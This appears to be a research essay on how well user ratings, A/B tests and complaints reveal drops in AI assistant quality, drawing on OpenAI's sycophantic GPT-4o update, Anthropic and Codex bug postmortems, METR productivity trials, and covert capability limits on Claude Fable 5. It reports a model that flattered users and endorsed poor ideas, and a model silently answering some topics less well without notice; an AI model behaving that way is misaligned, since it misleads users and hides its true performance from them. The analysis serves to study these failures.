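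Google's users also put up with slower results. In 2017 Google compared its speed with Bing's on certain popular queries. Bing's first result arrived sooner 98% of the time, typically by about 300 milliseconds. A quarter of the time, Google's results page took more than three seconds to load. Google responded with a project to reduce the delay, but it had kept more than 80% of the market throughout. The comparison wasn't an experiment, so it can't show how many searches Google lost because of the delay. It does show that a company can fall behind on an important aspect of quality while its market share remains high.

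Whinston mentioned both Google's quality and its contracts as possible reasons for the weak response, and the ablations can't separate the two. The ablations also can't show what might happen if everyone's results got worse. When only a small share of users see bad results, newspapers don't write about the decline, friends don't recommend an alternative, and competitors don't advertise against it. A drop in quality that affected all users for years could therefore have a larger effect than the same drop in a three-month experiment.

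### From search engines to AI assistants

All of these experiments concern search, so we can only infer how much they apply to AI assistants. Switching between assistants may well be easier than switching between search engines. A person can paste the same question into a second assistant and compare the answers, and a software company that pays for access to one model can often send its requests to another with modest changes to its code. But saved conversations, annual contracts, and assistants built into phones and office software discourage switching.

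In the simple model, easier switching narrows the margins, so more users leave when quality drops. If every margin in the evenly spread example were half as wide, a one-point loss would drive away 2% of users instead of 1%. That is still a small effect, but a developer would need only a quarter as many users to detect it. The response could be much larger among customers who regularly test several models on their own tasks, because they have already done most of the work that switching requires.

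Revenue could be even harder to interpret for AI services than for search. Some AI services charge by the amount of text the model reads and writes. If a worse model needs three attempts at a task that used to take one, the customer pays for all three, and revenue rises until the customer gives up or leaves. If the customer pays a fixed subscription fee instead, the extra attempts raise the developer's costs and bring in no extra revenue.

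Easier switching also makes no difference unless people notice that the answers have become worse. Irrelevant results in a search for a shop are obvious at once, but a person who asks an assistant to summarise a long contract may not discover for months, if ever, that it left out an important clause. Until then they have no reason to rate the answer badly, ask again or try a competitor.

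## Do ratings and A/B tests measure the quality that matters?

Users sometimes prefer a worse answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in an A/B test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

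Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test that followed, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

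The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said that it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI weighed good scores against the impressions of a few experts and went with the scores. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI checks on the order of hundreds of signals before a release, and argues that having so many makes it easy to believe they cover everything.

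OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Some users complained at once. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

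The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The A/B test had therefore presumably compared a sycophantic model with a more sycophantic one. Even a perfect metric would have shown only the difference between them, not how much the baseline had already worsened.

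### Why a larger test would not have helped

The test covered only a small number of users, but a larger one would probably have given the same answer with more confidence. The result of an A/B test has three parts:

measured difference = true change in quality + bias + random error

More data reduces only the random error. Suppose that HH's answers were worse in a way that would lower the thumbs-up rate by one point, but that users' liking for flattery raised it by two. (OpenAI has not published the real figures, so these are assumptions.) The measured difference would then centre on a gain of one point. With a baseline rate of 75%, the chance of a significant result in favour of the worse version grows with the size of the test:

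| Ratings per arm | Chance that the worse version looks significantly better |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 14% |
| 30,000 | 81% |
| 300,000 | Almost 100% |

Errors that users overlook distort ratings less, because they make the measured loss in quality smaller but don't make it look like a gain. Collecting more ratings can still reveal the smaller loss, unless users notice none of the errors.

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That may help, but HH also did better on daily return, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. A direct test for sycophancy would have been more useful, and OpenAI has since said it is adding such tests to its release process.

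Lambert raises another possibility, that HH was a better assistant for most requests but a bad one for personal reflection and debate. In that case, the A/B test measured average quality correctly, and the mistake was to judge the model by that average alone.

### Who chooses to rate

Bias can come from the choice to rate, even if every rating is an honest and accurate judgment. Let q be the share of answers that satisfy users, and let r₊ and r₋ be the probabilities that satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating. The thumbs-up rate is then

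q r₊ / (q r₊ + (1 − q) r₋)

This equals q only when both groups are equally likely to rate. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose raw feedback implied 34% quality, against a corrected estimate of 83%. By the formula, dissatisfied users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied users to produce that gap. The 83% is weak evidence of the true figure, because it appears to come from the correction method that Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, are proposing. But the formula does show that a raw rate alone is a poor guide to quality. About 80% of the sampled ratings of Claude were thumbs-up. If Claude's dissatisfied users were also 9.5 times as likely to rate, about 97% of its answers would be satisfying.

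Morandi and Viswanathan also simulated biased feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best correction was off by 4 to 13 points, but it needed outside information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without that information, the corrected estimates were off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rates produce the same ratings.

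An A/B test removes much of this problem. If r₊ and r₋ are the same in both arms, a fall in q always lowers the thumbs-up rate, although the size of the fall may be distorted. But the new version may change who rates. Suppose satisfied users rate 1% of answers, dissatisfied users rate 2%, and the share of satisfying answers falls from 80% to 78%. The thumbs-up rate would fall from 66.7% to 63.9%. But if the new version's warmth leads satisfied users to rate 1.2% of answers, the thumbs-up rate rises to 68%. A developer could catch this by comparing how many ratings each arm receives, since the new version would receive about 15% more.

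Over longer periods, the mix of raters can change because the model improves. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that complaints about basic failures may become rarer as models improve, leaving other kinds of conversation overrepresented among the ratings.

### What users can judge on the spot

The best evidence that users misjudge answers comes from experiments in which everyone had to give a rating, which rules out self-selection. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the commenters. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

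In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were more likely to use it again. Yet the model left them more convinced that they were right (by 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 28% and 10%). Participants only stated an intention to return, and flattery is especially tempting in personal disputes. A user debugging a program would probably be less impressed by praise.

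The Claude ratings show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations in which the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they showed signs of adopting a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, which they often said they regretted. Ratings therefore seem to reflect the harm that users recognise. These are correlations, though, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

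Praise in conversation is also hard to interpret. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from the public LMSYS and WildChat collections. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative. They then used a language model to find more examples. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and they observed that users tended to praise the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before complaints, so they don't explain most of the negative feedback. This suggests complaints are a more reliable sign of quality than praise. OpenAI likewise says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

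### Losses that appear later

Users may well give a thumbs-up to working code with a hidden bug, or to a plausible but false date, and few will go back to change the rating when they discover the mistake.

Software companies can measure some of these delayed problems. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, compares survey data in which most developers felt that AI had boosted their work with records that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. There was no randomised control group, so AI may not have caused all of these increases. But a rating collected when the model wrote the code could not have reflected any of these later problems.

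### Developers who thought they were faster

People who have finished a task can also misjudge how much AI helped them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

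The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had done so by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. They were wrong about the effect of AI, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without it and compares the times. A user who rates a single answer likewise has no other answer to compare it with.

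After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the main AI tool in the study, even though the work had become slower. A company that looked only at retention would have concluded that the tool was helping and missed the slowdown. The tool may have helped in other ways, since some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and Becker and colleagues think that developers misjudging their speed is unlikely to be the only reason so many continued.

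The trial was small, and its slowdown should not be applied to current tools. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a larger experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time needed by 18% among the ten developers who had taken part before (interval: 38% reduction to 9% increase) and by 4% among new recruits (interval: 15% reduction to 9% increase). Neither result is statistically significant, and METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

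Without a reliable experiment, estimates of the gain depend largely on what people report. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). When asked instead about the value of their work, they reported a median increase of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

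The trial shows that people can use a tool for many hours, on work they know well, and still be wrong about whether it saves them time. But this doesn't show that users would fail to notice a change between two versions of a model. A developer who overestimates AI's benefit by 40 percentage points might do so equally for both versions, and the error would then cancel out.

### What users notice that tests miss

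A formal test can only find a problem that someone thought to test for. Users try a model on all sorts of tasks, and one of them may notice a failure nobody anticipated. OpenAI's release checks missed the sycophancy of HH, but vocal ChatGPT users identified it within two days. Earlier, in March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked his staff to look into these emails. User complaints have also exposed serious bugs in the software that serves models.

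These reports were useful for a different reason than ratings are, because one example can establish that something happens, while measuring how often it happens takes many observations. Anyone could check the cereal cafe example by pasting the question into ChatGPT. Developers can also learn what to look for from a written complaint, whereas a fall in the average rating only shows that something may be wrong.

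Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much the content of a complaint helps models improve an answer. They planted errors, such as reversed cause and effect or a missing essential detail, in answers to 500 difficult questions. They also collected 1,000 answers from real conversations in which the user had complained. Two models then tried to improve each answer with and without the user's feedback. The feedback on the planted errors was simulated.

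| Answers | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

A second finding concerns whether automated judges can replace users, as some developers hope. The team selected real conversations in which only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which answer was better. It chose the corrected answer in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. Liu and colleagues earlier found mixed results when they used complaints to improve models, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that biased judges explain such results.

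The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints. A language model was used to judge whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators on planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but only weakly on real complaints (0.24). For real complaints, "fixed" also meant that the new answer addressed the complaint, which favours a model that was given the complaint. The study's filter classified only about 48% of the real feedback as relevant to other users who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal preference, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe.

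### Does A/B testing favour retention over helpfulness?

A/B tests miss certain losses in quality. Some critics also worry that if a company releases whichever version brings users back most often, it will gradually select models that are good at keeping users, whether or not those models help them. Flattery, a question at the end of every answer, and never responding "I don't know" can all keep users coming back, and may be easier to produce than better answers.

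The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't follow that helpfulness must fall. Suppose that a version's retention score is H + S, where H comes from helping users and S from everything else that brings them back. If H and S vary independently among the candidates, the winner will tend to be above average on both. Helpfulness falls only if the versions with more S have enough less H. When scores follow a bell curve, this happens if

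correlation between H and S < −(standard deviation of H) / (standard deviation of S)

So if candidates vary twice as much in S as in H, a correlation below −0.5 is enough. Nobody has published these quantities for real candidates.

The HH episode is the best evidence for the argument, because OpenAI soon judged the version that won on daily return to be worse. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced regular usage tracking, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that return rates had become an important measure by April 2025. OpenAI later released GPT-5, which was less validating and considered safer by experts. In October, Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

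Some evidence points the other way. Lambert spoke to leading trainers of model behaviour at several companies and wrote that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He attributes the sycophancy to an error in training and evaluation. His sources may well be right about their own intentions, but a model can still be selected for retention if someone else chooses the release by its return rate. A stronger objection is that A/B tests exert little selection pressure. OpenAI chose HH from a handful of candidates, whereas training on thumbs ratings can adjust a model over a vast number of answers. By OpenAI's account, training produced most of the sycophancy and the A/B test failed to stop it. OpenAI also withdrew HH despite its good numbers. A spokesperson defends return rate as a metric because people return to ChatGPT when they find it useful, which must be partly true.

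One bad release doesn't establish a general tendency. A developer could test for one by having experts compare answers from the winning and losing versions in its past A/B tests, without knowing which was which. If the versions that won on retention often lost on quality, the critics would be right. The closest published result is from Meta, where training for Love Reactions made them more common and the answers less helpful. But training on a signal optimizes for it much more strongly than choosing among a few finished models does.

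## How were accidental drops in model quality discovered?

ChatGPT users recognised the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update within two days. Faults that spoil only some answers take longer to find. Anthropic has published postmortems of two periods in which its products got worse. Both times, users complained for weeks before engineers found all the causes.

### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for equally good answers on all of them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs in this system that overlapped in August and September.

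The first problem began on 5 August, when some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spreads work across servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

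The second bug, a configuration error on the Google chips, began on 25 August. It occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug began on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). Claude writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from the most probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4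 and Opus 3. It has not published the share of traffic affected by the second and third bugs.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Before fully releasing a new version of a model, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try it, and gives it to a small "canary" group. None of this caught the bugs. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a wrong token breaks a line of code, Claude may repair it, and an evaluation that scores only the finished program will record a success.

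The small share of affected requests would also have made the first bug hard to find. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, Claude normally solves 60% of them, and 0.8% of them (four tasks) go to the wrong server. Even if Claude failed all four, the score would fall by only about half a point, while its standard error is 2.2 points. Anthropic also wasn't running its quality evaluations continuously on the live system, where the routing error occurred, but it has since said that it will.

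At first, the bug would have been hard to detect from user ratings too. Suppose the wrong servers raised the thumbs-down rate on affected answers from 10% to 20%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise by 0.08 percentage points. By the rule of 16, detecting that rise would take 2.25 million ratings from before the bug and as many from after it began. With 16% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise by 1.6 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 5,600 ratings from each period.

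Complaints surged on 29 August, when the share of affected requests began to grow. But Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems, and it didn't immediately suspect the routine change it had made that day.

Anthropic could have helped with both problems by comparing ratings of answers from the wrong servers with ratings of all other answers. Under the same assumptions, this comparison would have needed fewer than a hundred independent ratings of answers from the wrong servers to reach 80% power. It also would have required a record of which server produced each rated answer, and someone who thought to divide the ratings that way.

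Requests sent to the wrong servers probably explain only part of the 2.3-point fall in Claude's thumbs-up rate between August and September. Even if 16% of all requests had gone to those servers throughout the first half of September, and the thumbs-down rate on those requests had doubled, the monthly thumbs-up rate would have fallen by only about 1.3 points.

Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce. A thumbs-down or a bug report therefore gave them a conversation they could read as well as a complaint to count. The third bug was hard to reproduce even with an example, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers turned on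 debugging tools.

User reports eventually led Anthropic to the bugs. In early August the reports looked like normal variation, but by the end of the month they were frequent and persistent enough for the company to open an investigation. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits "detailed community reports" with helping the company identify and isolate the first bugs it fixed. Reports also helped after engineers understood a bug. After undoing the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5, they noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug, and they undid the change for that model eight days after the Haiku fix.

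Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by quietly making Claude worse at busy times. Anthropic denies ever doing this and attributes the problems entirely to the bugs. Its explanation is detailed and technically plausible, but outsiders can't verify it because the evidence is on Anthropic's servers.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces them to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect developers who used Claude directly through Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to access the model.

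On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. High effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's earlier tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could switch back, and Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most stayed on the default. On 7 April the company reversed the decision. Anthropic had made this trade-off deliberately, and it learned from the feedback how much users minded.

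The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which a short test would never create. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, also made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. They later had two Claude models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant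 code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

The bug probably affected a measure unrelated to quality. Deleting the reasoning prevented the system from reusing stored text from earlier turns, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits too quickly. A system can count these reuse failures on every request, without waiting for anyone to judge an answer. But they also have harmless causes, and a developer who saw them rise might have looked only for a billing problem.

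The third change went out on 16 April, during the investigation. Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a command) and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in quality. Engineers then ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

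The company did not publish the size of that evaluation. If a model solves 60% of the tasks and the 3% means three percentage points, detecting the drop reliably would take about 4,300 independent attempts per version by the rule of 16. Running a wide set of evaluations also makes it more likely that one will show a bad result by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed a similar drop, and in any case removing a line of instructions does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

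Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to a single fault. Early reports were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff could reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic credits the discovery to people who sent feedback from inside the program or posted examples that others could repeat. It has since promised to have more staff use the public version and to release risky changes gradually.

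Revenue would have been a poor indicator of model quality in these weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, but ten days earlier it had described the company's growth as "runaway". When revenue is growing that fast, losing some dissatisfied customers only slows growth slightly, and nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown otherwise.

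### What one team's logs could prove

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, filed a public complaint that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that the complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. The analysis behind the complaint, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls recorded between 30 January and 1 April. Claude produced the analysis from the team's data.

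| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These changes are too large to be due to chance. The share of the team's messages that showed frustration also rose, from 5.8% before 8 March to 9.8% afterwards. The logs are good evidence that Claude Code behaved differently for this team and that the team was less happy with it.

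They are much weaker evidence of the cause. Most of the fall in files read per edit came before 4 March, the date of the first change that Anthropic confirmed, so either something else had gone wrong in February or the team's work had changed. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6, that February. In early March the team also went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. Different projects may need different amounts of reading, and people may interrupt agents for different reasons when they supervise ten instead of two.

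The baseline was small and unstable. Judging by the percentages, there were about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 15,000 in the third. Within the supposedly good period, the number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first week to 5.2 two weeks later. Some measures were also designed after the decline. The team wrote a script to catch phrases such as "should I continue?", and it found 173 matches between 8 and 25 March and none before. But the team had chosen the phrases in response to incidents, so the script was bound to find matches in the period when those incidents happened.

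The analysis attributes the drop in quality to a reduction in the model's reasoning. From early March the logs no longer contained the reasoning text, so the analysis estimated its length from the length of a code attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, reasoning had already shrunk by about two-thirds by late February. The estimate may be right, but the team couldn't check whether the relationship still held once the text was gone. Even a real reduction could have come from the new model, a different setting or easier tasks.

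A control group could have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the workload. This could have been a second team doing similar work on an unchanged version over the same weeks, or Laurenzo's team running an old version on its new tasks. Customers can rarely make such comparisons, because the developer controls which versions are available. The audit's most practical suggestion is that Anthropic count corrections such as "no, keep going" across all users, since a sudden rise might give an earlier warning than bug reports.

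### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI went through something similar with Codex, its coding agent. Complaints increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, although neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. OpenAI assigned engineers to investigate full-time for a week. Tibo (2025) reported for the team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they found no single large cause.

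OpenAI found several small problems. A bug in the way Codex selected tokens had made it switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. This was too rare to change an average rating much, but the switch was obvious to users, and engineers could match their reports to the bug. Codex also performed slightly worse in evaluations on some older hardware. The team had trained models to predict hourly retention from details such as the hardware, software version and time of day, and their results gave some support to this finding, so OpenAI removed the hardware. Retention was evidently more informative when the team broke it down this way than as a single figure for the whole product.

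Part of the problem came from how people used Codex. Over time, they connected more external tools, and more of their sessions used compaction, in which Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each additional compaction. Users whose conversations grew longer could therefore be right to complain of worse results even though the model had not changed.

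To make complaints easier to trace, OpenAI linked each report to the hardware that had produced the answer. It also moved all its employees to the public version of Codex and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

Even so, the search missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, says he traced a problem that shipped on 1 October and was still there when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. It changed the settings of the commands that Codex ran on some users' computers. Fitch says the fault produced no obvious error messages and appeared only in public releases on certain setups. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026.

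### Complaints that were wrong

Some complaints turn out to have no basis. During the 2026 dispute, many users said that Claude was worst during business hours in the United States. The Laurenzo audit checked this against its own logs. After 8 March, Claude's estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what the complaint implied. The audit still found some bad hours in the early evening and interpreted them as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning. But when data is split by hour, some hours can look unusual by chance. The best hour, with more than five times the typical amount of reasoning, contained only 13 blocks.

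This data comes from only one team and measures the length of reasoning rather than the quality of answers. But it shows how easily a pattern can seem real to many people. Someone who has heard that Claude is worse in the afternoon will remember the afternoons when it did badly.

OpenAI also evaluated web search and two months of changes to Codex's instructions, and found no harm from either. Users had complained that Codex was getting slower, but OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. Some of those users were probably right, though. OpenAI was measuring its own systems, while the fault that Fitch describes was on users' computers, and he writes that such faults produce vague reports that the program "feels slow". In a few sessions, OpenAI also found the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

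Because most updates do no serious harm, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten makes a model noticeably worse, and that complaints rise after 90% of the harmful updates and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, complaints would rise after nine harmful ones and 18 harmless ones, so two out of three rises would be false alarms. A developer who took every rise as proof of degradation would usually be wrong, but ignoring them all would mean missing nine real losses.

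### How long the faults lasted

The faults with known dates lasted from four days to more than three months.

| Fault | Affected | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at peak | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | Some Sonnet 4 requests | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude: wrong tokens | Some Haiku 3.5 requests | 25 August to 4 September 2025 | 10 |
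| Claude: wrong tokens | Probably some Opus 3 requests | 25 August to 12 September 2025 | 18 |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Most users | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Sessions resumed after an hour | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code: brevity | Three models | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 |
| Codex: changed settings | Some computers | 1 October 2025 to 8 January 2026 | 99 |

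The dates run to the first fix, or for Codex to Fitch's report, so they include the time needed to notice a problem and find its cause. Some users waited longer because the fix for the server problem did not reach every platform until 18 September.

The shortest delay is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic would normally catch a bad instruction, because its engineers were already looking for faults when they released that one. The stray characters also disappeared fairly quickly, perhaps because one example was enough to prove that something was broken. They probably lasted only 56.5 hours on two of the Opus models, the duration that Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, gives for an earlier fault on the same models. The lower effort setting lasted longest of the Claude faults, even though Anthropic knew about it from the first day.

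The table can include only faults that somebody found, so it makes detection look easier than it is. Suppose there are 400 small drops and 100 large ones, and developers discover 80% of the large drops but only 10% of the small ones. They would discover 80 large drops and 40 small ones, so two-thirds of the known cases would be large, although large drops make up only a fifth of the total. The recorded delays are also too short on average, because a fault that is still undiscovered after a year isn't in the table.

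Some suspected drops also remain unresolved. Users on Reddit complained that Claude Code was handing more work to Haiku, a cheaper model. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's second postmortem does not discuss this complaint. The postmortem also does not explain the decline that Laurenzo's team recorded in February. Either could be a real but unconfirmed drop in quality or another false alarm.

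## Can feedback reveal a loss confined to a few users or topics?

The first of the Claude bugs in August 2025 initially affected less than 1% of one model's requests. In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately weakened a new model, Claude Fable 5, on a much smaller share of requests and decided not to tell the affected users when this happened.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. It was the first publicly available model in Anthropic's most capable class, and the company added classifiers, programs that look for risky requests. If someone asked about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. If someone asked about building frontier AI models, for example about designing AI chips or training infrastructure, Fable 5 still answered, but less well than it could, and the user saw no notice.

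Anthropic announced the safeguards only in the original version of its *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the relevant section in full. Anthropic planned to rewrite the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it ran, or retrain a small part of the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

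Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up other AI developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it wanted to stop the people most willing to break that rule. It explained the secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to learn what gets past it, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model sooner and catch few harmless requests by mistake.

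Critics objected most to the secrecy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that users can't report mistakes they can't see, although user reports had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. The limits could also have spread to more topics without outsiders noticing. Some safety researchers hesitated to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their work counted as frontier development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Lambert calling the policy "appalling". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* defends Anthropic's right to keep its model from competitors, but considers the hidden limits a serious mistake.

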